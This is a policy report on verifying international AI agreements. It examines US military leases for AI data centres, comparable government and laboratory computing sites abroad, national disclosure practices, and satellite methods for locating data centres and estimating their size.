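The legal authority is section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets a military department lease out land that it is not using but wants to keep. A lease normally lasts no more than five years, and the department can revoke it at will. The department's secretary may grant a longer term or give up the right to revoke after finding that this promotes national defence or serves the public interest. The department must normally hold a competition for the lease.

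Bidders see most of the contract before they bid. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the notice for the January offer, came with a sample lease and term sheet, and the Army told bidders it would not negotiate the substantive clauses. The November offer works the same way. A verifier who obtained the samples would therefore know much of what a signed lease is likely to contain, though the Army reserves the right to change any term.

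Once it has chosen a developer, the Army negotiates the rent and remaining terms with that company alone. It must also complete an environmental review before it signs. These reviews usually produce a public description of the project, which could be the first detailed account of a campus available to outsiders. The July 2025 order encourages exemptions from review, which could leave outsiders with less information.

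The developer then builds and runs the campus at its own expense. Under the November terms, it cannot pledge the land as security for a loan, and the Army will generally reject any financing that restricts the Army's right to end the lease. If the United States joined an agreement on AI, that right would give the government some leverage over a tenant who refused to let inspectors in.

Before the lease runs out, the developer must remove the campus and restore the land to its earlier condition. The November terms also require the Army to approve a removal plan before it signs, and the developer to post a bond or letter of credit before it disturbs any ground. An independent engineer calculates the amount without counting the equipment's resale value, and the parties revisit it every five years. Because the engineer needs to know what is on the site to estimate the cost of removal, the estimates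 could give a verifier a regular record of the buildings and power plant if the Army agreed to share them, but they need not list the chips.

### Rent paid in computing

The rent, in money or in kind, must at least equal the lease's market value, which the Army determines by appraisal. In its January notice, the Army said its objective was the highest financial return. By May it had decided to take no cash for Fort Bliss and Dugway. A spokesperson told Truthout (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*) that the Army would instead receive "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities" for military use.

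The Army has not published the size of this portion, and the rule about market value sets only a minimum, which could be very low. Suppose the market rent for the Fort Bliss land were $100 million a year, or about $72,000 an acre, and an H100 rented for $2 an hour. Both prices are illustrative, and the first is probably far too high for land in the Texas desert. The land rent would buy 50 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 5,700 H100s running continuously, or 0.3% of what a 3 GW campus could hold.

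The Army may well have bargained for much more, as the words "key portion" suggest. Even 5,700 chips would exceed the 5,000-chip cluster that Scher and Thiergart gave as an example of what a verifier might have to find. An Army official has said the computing would support drone swarms, simulations and real-time analysis of operations. The Army is unlikely to discuss any of these with a foreign inspector.

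At the nine bases in the November offer, developers must provide backup electricity as part of their rent, but the Army has not asked for computing. The Air Force will accept rent as money or as goods and services of equal value. If a developer builds its own power supply, the Air Force also wants first claim on the electricity during an outage.

### Who may use, enter and supply the data centres

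#### Customers

All of these offers allow developers to rent computing to commercial customers. The Air Force mainly wants commercial data centres. Its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* does not promise any Air Force business and says that any Air Force unit that became a customer would negotiate a separate contract. At Fort Bliss and Dugway, the developers may sell whatever computing the Army does not take, while at the nine bases they must find customers for all of it. If the Army got the isolated Top Secret campuses it would most like at those nine bases, the customers would almost certainly be government agencies and their contractors.

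#### The Army's share

Neither the Army nor the developers have explained what "dedicated" computing would mean at Fort Bliss and Dugway. It could mean a separate building, a locked room, or a guaranteed number of chips in a shared hall. The difference matters for inspection. If the Army had a separate building, inspectors could visit the commercial halls without entering it. In a shared hall, the Army could object to any inspection on the ground that its own work was running there.

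#### The gate

The Air Force has the clearest policy on entry. It will try to "move the fence" so that the data centre has its own perimeter and entrance, separate from the base's. Where the location makes this impossible, construction workers and data centre staff must meet the base's security requirements. The first arrangement would be much easier for an inspector, who would not need a pass from the base commander.

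The Army has made no similar promise in public. DefenseScoop reported that bidders in January had to submit a security plan, and the National Law Review warns that base access rules may complicate construction and daily operations. Some of the parcels may be near the edge of a base, where the fence would be easier to move. Task & Purpose found that one area offered at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that several at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing.

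#### Owners and equipment

For the nine bases, the Army accepts only companies organised in the United States and under majority American ownership and control. Foreign investors can therefore hold a minority stake if they pass the Army's review for foreign influence and are not on its lists of excluded parties. Bidders must also declare which equipment is domestic and which is foreign, and some batteries face further restrictions. If the Army kept these declarations up to date, they could help a verifier check a count of the chips.

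### Congress and local objections

Congress has considered much stricter limits on equipment. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee rejected amendments on data centres while working on the annual defence policy bill (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). It did accept one from Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, that would ban Chinese-built components from data centres on military bases. This was the only regulation of such data centres in the committee's bill, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026).

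The Army opposed the ban, calling it an "unworkable standard" that would drive away its commercial partners and more than $1.3 billion in private capital. That sum cannot be the full cost of Fort Bliss and Dugway. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the companies are investing billions of dollars in each project, and at Paducah's cost per gigawatt, a 3 GW campus would cost more than $160 billion. The Army may have been counting only an early stage. Its warning also suggests that the developers could still withdraw in July.

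If the ban's final wording covered everything installed in the data centre, it would also bar a Chinese inspectorate from using its own cameras or seals there.

The House passed its version of the policy bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so the ban was still some way from becoming law.

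House Republicans handling the separate defence budget bill rejected an amendment from Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, that would have banned AI data centres on all federal land. Tlaib later introduced the ban as a standalone bill. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the Republicans did include language in the budget bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for bases. This scrutiny could make more information about the projects public if Congress keeps the language and the results are published.

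The Pentagon may also pay for data centres itself. Mother Jones reports that in May it asked for another $30 billion to build very large ones. Data centres built with that money would not need a private developer, so there might be no public call for bids and no sample lease for a verifier to read.

Local opposition has been strongest around Fort Bliss. In *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, dated 21 May, Escobar (2026) told the Army Secretary that residents were worried about the project's size, location, security, environmental effects and demands on infrastructure. She feared the Army was making the important decisions before residents had clear answers. The local water utility, El Paso Water, said in April that it had only recently joined the discussion and had only preliminary information.

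Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised a different objection, telling Truthout he feared that developers would get the land far below the market price, which would amount to a large public subsidy. The Army's spokesperson replied that the developers carry the whole financial risk and that taxpayers gain because the Army gets computing without paying cash for it. This does not really answer Slocum, because the public cannot judge whether the price is fair until the Army publishes the land's appraised value and the share of the computing that the Army gets.

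The spokesperson said the Army chose these two proposals because their designs would not burden local communities or utilities. The Air Force requires bidders to show how they would protect local electricity and water supplies. The Army's November offer requires bidders to assess likely opposition and explain how they would respond to it.

State and local governments may have little power to insist on more. The National Law Review notes that some of the nine bases are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which can limit state and local regulation. That could also leave outsiders with fewer documents. At Portsmouth, SB Energy's applications to the Ohio regulator showed where the data centres would stand, but a developer on one of these bases might never have to file anything similar.

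## Comparable sites in other countries

Britain and France both have or plan AI computers on nuclear-research or military land. Most of those with a published size are small compared with the American campuses, though a developer wants to build a 1 GW campus in Scotland. Far less is public about China and Russia, and much of it is old. Neither country normally announces what it installs at its weapons laboratories, so the lack of public information does not mean they have little computing at such sites.

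### Commercial campuses

#### Culham

The best-documented site is Culham, the Oxfordshire campus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which leads Britain's fusion research. In January 2025 the government made Culham its first AI Growth Zone, an area where data centres get help with planning and grid connections. A month later, UKAEA's *Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder* (2025) set out an offer to companies of about 10 acres and 100 MW, enough for about 64,000 H100s. UKAEA expected up to 20 MW of that, or equivalent services, to be available on demand for fusion and other research.

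Culham has a strong grid connection because the JET fusion experiment, which ran there until 2023, needed short bursts of very high power. UKAEA gives the available supply as 575 MW at peak and 144 MW continuously. A data centre needs continuous power, so the connection could support about 92,000 H100s. Using the peak figure would give 370,000. The government also wants each growth zone to reach 500 MW eventually. None of these official power figures measures how many chips are installed.

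The land is inside a patrolled fence and behind tall trees, which UKAEA said would make the data centre "invisible to the outside world". The trees would hide it from the road but not from satellites. Private companies already work on the campus, so visitors are more routine there than at a weapons laboratory.

UKAEA does not appear to have chosen a developer. Addison (2025), in *Data centre developer SUB1 enlisted for UK Atomic Energy Centre Authority's AI*, reported that UKAEA had appointed SUB1, but as an adviser. An undated Culham Campus page still has a call for a long-term investment partner. On 30 November 2026, Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026) listed the data centre as one of three proposed for the county.

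Culham may also get a large battery. Green reports in *Statera proposes 500MW UK battery storage project* on a planning application for one that would connect to the campus substation in 2027. The battery could charge or discharge at five times the data centre's planned load, so measuring the substation's total power would reveal little about the computers.

#### Chapelcross

The largest British proposal is at Chapelcross in southern Scotland, beside a nuclear power station that closed in 2004. A Russian-language news report, *На площадке бывшей АЭС в Шотландии построят ЦОД-кампус на 1 ГВт* (2026), says CX Tech has applied to build eight data centre buildings there with a total capacity of 1 GW, enough for about 640,000 H100s. The land comes from the property arm of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up old nuclear sites.

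CX Tech would build between 2027 and 2035 if it gets permission this year. Permission may be difficult to get, because the Scottish Green Party has called for the application to be refused and the Scottish Parliament has backed a temporary moratorium on very large data centres. This information comes from a single press report, but a verifier could check it against the planning application.

#### Defence land

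There is no public sign that Britain has offered military bases to AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) describes the help available to developers without mentioning defence land. This omission is weak evidence, because the Ministry of Defence could make its own arrangements.

The closest case is a commercial campus proposed at Graven Hill, next to an army barracks outside Bicester. BeBeez reports that it would need up to 435 MW, including 290 MW for computing equipment. That 290 MW would power about 220,000 H100s. The developer has had outline permission since 2023, but Oxford Clarion still described the data centre as a proposal at the end of November 2026. Nothing suggests that the army would use it.

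#### Russia's nuclear plants

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has a commercial data centre at Udomlya, beside its Kalinin nuclear power station. Its design capacity is about 48 MW, enough for about 31,000 H100s if the whole building held AI servers. But it was built as a general-purpose data centre, and no reliable public figure exists for the number of AI chips inside.

### Laboratory machines

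#### Sunrise at Culham

Culham is also getting a fusion research supercomputer called Sunrise. UKAEA's *£45 million for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gives its power as 1.4 MW. That would run about 900 H100s at a PUE of 1.2.

The advertised computing speed suggests a larger machine. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy*, Sunrise will deliver up to 6.76 exaflops, or 6.76 billion billion calculations a second. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Sunrise would therefore equal about 6,800 H100s if the government counted 16-bit calculations and about 3,400 if it counted 8-bit ones, though it might have counted even less precise ones. The true figure is probably between 900 and 6,800, since Sunrise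 uses AMD chips that are likely to be more efficient than H100s.

The government first aimed to have Sunrise running in June 2026, but a later Culham Campus page gave the date as October. UKAEA does not seem to have confirmed that it has started. In September, UKAEA announced plans to connect Sunrise to the STELLAR-AI platform at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in the United States (*UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026). If researchers in each country can run work on the other's computers, Britain's records of its own researchers' projects will not cover everything Sunrise is used for.

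#### Alice Recoque

Alice Recoque will be France's main public machine on the premises of the atomic energy commission (CEA), which does both civil research and nuclear weapons work. AMD (2025) says the CEA will operate the machine, while GENCI, the national agency for scientific computing, leads the project. GENCI's *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected* puts the budget at €554 million over five years.

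The CEA planned to install the Alice Recoque supercomputer at its TGCC computing centre during 2026 and open it to French and European users in 2027. It should exceed one exaflop on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers. Matching that would take at least 15,000 H100s, but this is only a rough guide to its AI capacity because AI models mostly use less precise numbers.

#### The Tianhe machines

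China's National University of Defense Technology is a military university that designs supercomputers. Its best-known machines, the Tianhe series, are in national supercomputing centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha, which also serve civilian users. One of them, Tianhe-2, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013 and drew about 18 MW excluding cooling, enough to run about 14,000 H100s.

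Computers at civilian sites can still be used for military work. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the university and the three centres in 2015, it said it believed that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were used in "nuclear explosive activities". This was a rival government's accusation, and the department did not specify in its notice how much of the machines' time went to such work.

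The information about these machines is also getting older. Chinese centres used to enter their best systems in the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, but they have largely stopped entering new ones. Entry is voluntary, so outsiders cannot make them resume.

### Classified halls

#### Mont-Valérien

France has confirmed that it has a classified AI supercomputer, called Asgard, at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, just west of Paris. When the defence ministry ordered the machine, it said that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange would supply it, and that the ministry would use it to train and adapt AI models and to process secret data for the armed forces and defence companies (Ministère des Armées, 2024). It also said that the machine would have no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. The ministry did not publish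 the machine's power or number of chips.

OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, records the launch of Asgard in September 2025 and lists the French defence ministry and its AI agency, AMIAD, as the operators. The ministry expected Asgard to be fully operational by the end of that year. It is presumably now in use, although there is no later public confirmation. The claim that it is Europe's most powerful classified AI machine is hard to check because other governments do not publish the size of theirs.

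Asgard may run commercial models as well as the ministry's own. In December 2025 the ministry signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI that lets the armed forces and the CEA use its models. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying it will adapt the models to military data and run them on French infrastructure. The company did not say which computers it would use.

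France may add more classified data halls. Boursorama's *IA de défense* describes Arcadia, a military data and AI system that will use large data centres on French territory and smaller servers on ships, in vehicles and at command posts. The ministry plans to start introducing it in late 2027. The report doesn't give the data centres' locations or sizes.

#### Bruyères-le-Châtel

The military division of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, has its main computing complex at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The CEA's *CCMD* describes a centre there that has done classified work for the CEA and defence companies since 2022. The centre has 768 ordinary processors and a speed of about 2 petaflops, or 0.002 exaflops. A few dozen H100s could match that speed, so the centre would hardly matter to an agreement on AI.

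The division's own machine, EXA1, matters more. It supports the simulation programme France uses to maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. In Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*, a CEA programme director says that the second phase will meet the division's needs in AI as well as simulation. Because both kinds of work share the machine, giving an inspector its work records would reveal nuclear secrets.

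Mistral has a large commercial data centre in the same commune. AInauten's *France Advances Europe’s AI Future With NVIDIA Technologies*, a machine-written summary, gives its size as 44 MW, enough for about 28,000 H100s. Nothing shows that it stands on CEA land. A verifier who searched for AI computing at Bruyères-le-Châtel could easily misattribute it to the weapons laboratory.

#### Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories

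China's nuclear weapons laboratory is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, based in Mianyang. In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on procurement documents, that the academy had bought American chips, including Nvidia's, at least a dozen times since 2020, though it had been on a US export blacklist since 1997. A year later, Reuters found tenders in which Chinese military bodies sought Nvidia's AI chips, but only a few at a time.

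These reports are good evidence that the academy and the armed forces wanted such chips, but they do not establish that either has a large AI cluster. No reliable public figure exists for the power or chip count of any such cluster. Small purchases through resellers could add up to a large number of chips, and Chinese-made chips would not appear in a search for American ones.

Russia's oldest weapons laboratory is at Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow. It had a supercomputer of about one petaflop in 2011, but that machine is far too small and old to indicate the site's current capacity. In 2018 the laboratory confirmed that the authorities had detained several of its engineers for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its computers. Because the case became public through a crime, it is better evidence of how rarely such information gets out than of the laboratory's capacity for AI.

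### How much each country publishes

| Site | Host arrangement | Published size | Latest known status | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham data centre, UK | Commercial campus on UKAEA land | About 100 MW at first | Proposed, November 2026 | Strong for the offer; nothing built |
| Chapelcross, UK | Commercial campus on former nuclear land | 1 GW | Planning application, October 2026 | One press report |
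| Kalininsky, Russia | Commercial data centre beside a nuclear plant | About 48 MW by design | In operation | Moderate for the building, none for AI use |
| Sunrise, UK | Laboratory machine | 1.4 MW | Due to start in October 2026 | Strong for size, weaker for status |
| Alice Recoque, France | Laboratory machine | Over one exaflop | Due to open to users in 2027 | Strong |
| Tianhe-2, China | National centre, military designer | About 18 MW before cooling | Current use unclear | Strong for size in 2013, disputed for military use |
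| Asgard, France | Classified hall | None | Launched in September 2025 | Strong for existence, none for size |
| EXA1, France | Classified hall | Some performance figures | Second phase deployed | Strong for purpose, limited for AI use |
| Mianyang, China | Classified hall | None | Unknown | Good for chip purchases, none for size |
| Sarov, Russia | Classified hall | About one petaflop in 2011 | Unknown | Weak and old |

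Britain publishes the most about commercial sites. A public register lists even the £50,000 contract for advice on the Culham data centre, with its start and end dates (UKAEA, 2025). Planning files can list a campus's computing power separately from its total power, as at Graven Hill. From October 2026, large projects that want special government help are supposed to report their energy and water use each year, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, so developers who do not need the help can stay out.

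British subsidies could also help outsiders estimate how heavily a campus is being used, if the government published the savings for each site. From April 2027 it plans to cut electricity costs for data centres in some growth zones, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. It says a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. At the full Scottish rate, that saving would correspond to 3.3 million megawatt-hours, or an average draw of about 380 MW. Culham would not qualify, because the discounts are only for Scotland, Cumbria and the North East.

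France publishes detailed information about its open laboratory machines. GENCI reports that researchers asked for 171 million GPU hours at its three national centres in 2025, equivalent to about 19,500 GPUs running all year. Requests do not show what the chips actually did, but a verifier could compare them with the centres' capacity and with later project reports. France publishes no such figures for Asgard.

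This makes an open country much easier to check. A Chinese analyst could estimate the maximum size of the Culham data centre from Beijing in an afternoon. A British analyst would need satellite images, intelligence sources or an inspection to do the same for Mianyang. If both countries broke an agreement in the same way, Britain would be more likely to get caught.

The advantage is largest for commercial campuses, where developers need customers, planning permission and grid connections. It is much smaller for classified halls, because open countries keep those secret too. France has disclosed Asgard's location and supplier, but a foreign government still cannot work out how many chips it contains.

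Open records can also mislead a verifier into counting computing capacity that does not exist. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has designated five growth zones, each meant to be capable of supporting more than 500 MW. Together they would have at least 2.5 GW, more than Britain's current data centre capacity of roughly 2 GW. A verifier who counted announced capacity in Britain but only confirmed installations in China would find more AI computing at the British sites, even if China had more.

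These differences in openness between countries may not last. China could remove the tenders that reporters used, if it has not already done so. Britain could decide that it was revealing too much and stop publishing power figures for sensitive sites. An agreement that relied on voluntary publication would give every member a reason to publish less.

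## Locating and sizing a data centre from outside the fence

A government would struggle to hide a large data centre from satellites, even if it stopped publishing power figures. With good images of the cooling equipment, an outside analyst can usually estimate the power available to the computers to within a factor of about 1.4. Estimates of the number of chips are less certain because they depend on the chip model, and images cannot show who uses the chips.

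Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this method to catalogue the world's largest AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes each step, from the first rumour of a site to an estimate of its computing capacity.

### Finding the site and watching it grow

The analyst starts with a list of places to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says satellite images are a poor way to find data centres from scratch because the halls can look like any other big building. Public documents narrow the search. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post about the traces that AI projects leave, suggests watching federal contract notices, building permits, grid connection requests and job advertisements. Much of this work is already done for American bases and laboratories, since the solicitations name the sites and often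 give each parcel's acreage.

A rough location can be enough to find a data centre. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. This worked because Amazon repeats its designs. A military data centre built to an unfamiliar design would be harder to recognise.

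The next step is to watch each parcel for construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres across, sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Sharper commercial images cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars each, so an analyst might buy them only after the free ones show a change. Images taken before the roof goes on are worth buying, because the foundations can show where the rows of computers will stand.

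Outsiders can also use images to correct a developer's claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company, announced that it had completed the steel structures of a 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists checked this against an image from earlier that month, in which parts of the building had no foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by September 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A verifier who relied on the first announcement would have counted the 100 MW at least fifteen months too early.

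### Identifying the cooling equipment

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by looking for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a data centre's computing capacity. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, which has to leave the building, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing the building can do. Generators are a less reliable guide because some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they would need to run at full load. Substations are also an imperfect guide because they can serve neighbouring buildings, and in China they are often indoors, where they are hard to see from outside.

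The size of a substation can help outsiders check how much power a data centre can draw. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's announcements gave the same figure.

The analyst must also identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. Most of the equipment is recognisable in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but counting a chiller's fans requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Misidentifying the cooling can cause large errors in the capacity estimate. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic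 for a building of that size.

### What each type of image shows

Most of this work uses optical images, which are photographs taken from space. They need daylight and a clear sky, and they show only the outside of a building, but they can sometimes reveal whether it is running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such smears as part of its evidence that a building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating in August 2026.

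Thermal images show heat, so they should be better at distinguishing a working data centre from an empty shell. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites because the heat is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, may be the sharpest commercial thermal satellite, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres across. A large cooling-tower fan would cover only one or two pixels, so an analyst could probably see that a row of towers was warm but could not count the fans.

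Radar satellites send out their own signal and measure the echo. They work at night and through cloud, which makes them useful for following construction in rainy places, but they do not measure heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists both thermal and radar images of data centres as subjects for future research. There is much less public evidence for either than for optical images.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. In spring 2025, a photographer in a hired plane recorded 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, when the company had been offered permits for 15. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to judge when a site has started up.

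### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is PUE at full capacity. It tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power in summer. When it lacks better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

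One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The towers' water capacity, listed in a permit for the building, converts to about 212 MW. Assuming, for illustration, a cooling overhead of 1.1, the computers could draw about 191 MW and the whole facility about 230 MW. At 1.3 kW each, 191 MW would run about 147,000 H100s.

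The last conversion, from power to computing, is the weakest because chips differ so much. The Horinger data centre has 170 MW for its computers, and Epoch AI estimates that its Huawei chips supply the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee, has 946 MW and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which gives it about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger.

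Epoch AI normally infers the chip model from what the owner is known to have bought shortly before the building opened. This works for Google or Microsoft, but it would not work for a classified data hall whose owner buys chips in secret.

### The size of the error

The true cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but the errors have been smaller in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI could obtain the true capacity, and elsewhere its results were between 77% and 118% of estimates from other evidence. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

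These results may overstate the model's accuracy a little, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit some of the same reference data. The equipment also came from commercial sites, and a secret hall may use less standard equipment.

Independent sources can narrow the range of power estimates. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. Outsiders might have only one estimate for a closed site.

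Suppose an analyst found a hall with the same cooling equipment as Horinger's but did not know whose chips were inside. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, the analyst would put the computers' power between 121 and 238 MW. The chips could be as inefficient as Horinger's or as efficient as those at Colossus 2, so the hall could hold between 58,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents, an almost fivefold range.

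All these figures are for capacity. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, and a new building may have all its cooling equipment long before it has all its chips.

### How small a data centre can be found

The most specific test of satellite detection comes from Joshua Clymer, who published a data-centre classifier in 2025. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

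This is weak evidence for a precise threshold. *How to Catch a GPU*, which relies on Clymer's results, does not give the total size of his sample or the number of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labelled as data centres. If the sample included 20 large facilities and the classifier detected all of them, it could still miss up to 14% of large facilities in general (at 95% confidence). False alarms could be a bigger problem for a verifier who had to search a whole country. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would fall within it, drawing about 7.8 MW.

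Cooling is a physical reason to expect a threshold of roughly this size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) points out that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need them, or large chillers, while smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel. The building for those 10,000 H100-equivalents could cover as little as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

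The table gives their analysis by size, using their rough figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Few | High; difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | Good if unconcealed; uncertain if concealed |
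| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor units on or near a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings | Very low |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they think a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

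Some large data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet a data centre of this type can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, which together may well draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

#### What Epoch AI's catalogue covers

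Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much a small team can find with public sources. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and covered about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now has 96 sites, with 15.1 GW of power for their computers. The latest coverage estimate, from 6 November, is 45%, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%.

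The missing half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also learns of many sites from news reports and company announcements, so its coverage does not measure how often satellites would find a data centre that nobody had mentioned.

Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were in China. The method can work there, as it did at Horinger, but Epoch AI also had Huawei's disclosures. It would have no disclosures for an equivalent military site.

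### What changes at a closed site

The host state can bar aircraft and drones from flying over a base or laboratory, but it cannot bar satellites. It could try to blind the satellites or make their images misleading, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that states promise not to interfere with each other's remote sensing, as the United States and Russia did in their nuclear arms treaties. A verifier would also want its own satellites, or images from several suppliers, since the American government can restrict what American satellite companies collect and sell.

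#### Innocent explanations

The statistics on cooling towers come from ordinary commercial buildings, but a national laboratory may have cooling towers for a particle accelerator, a reactor or a conventional supercomputer. A base may have a power station, a hospital and large workshops. New cooling equipment at such a site would give an analyst good reason to ask questions, but it would not yet be evidence of a violation.

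A laboratory can also install a machine in an existing hall that already has cooling. The analyst may then see no cleared land or new building, and at most an extra row of chillers. Old images at least let the analyst establish what the site looked like before the agreement.

The power plants that developers plan to build next to data centres add to the confusion. Many gas plants have their own cooling towers or condensers, and an analyst could easily mistake some of these for the data centre's.

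#### Underground halls and hidden heat

Bases and weapons sites may already have tunnels and bunkers. A data centre inside one would have no visible hall, but it would produce as much heat as one on the surface. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could hide the heat by pumping it into a large body of water or by putting the computers inside a power plant.

Discharging the heat into a big river could hide it well from a thermal satellite. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 15.6 MW. If all of that heat went into a river carrying 100 cubic metres of water a second, it would warm the water by about 0.04°C once mixed, which the satellite would not detect. A stream carrying one cubic metre a second would warm by almost 4°C. A verifier should therefore pay particular attention to sites near a river or large reservoir. The Savannah River Site has both, including lakes that once cooled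 its reactors.

Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of underground pumps and fans, but they have to be close to the suspected hall. *How to Catch a GPU* treats them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites. On a base, the verifier would probably need the host state's permission to install them.

### American public records and their exemptions

Epoch AI relies heavily on local permits, and a closed site may have fewer of them because city and county building permits may not apply on federal land. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local disclosure laws vary even outside federal land. Four kinds of record are likely to remain for leased campuses, although the government can withhold parts of each.

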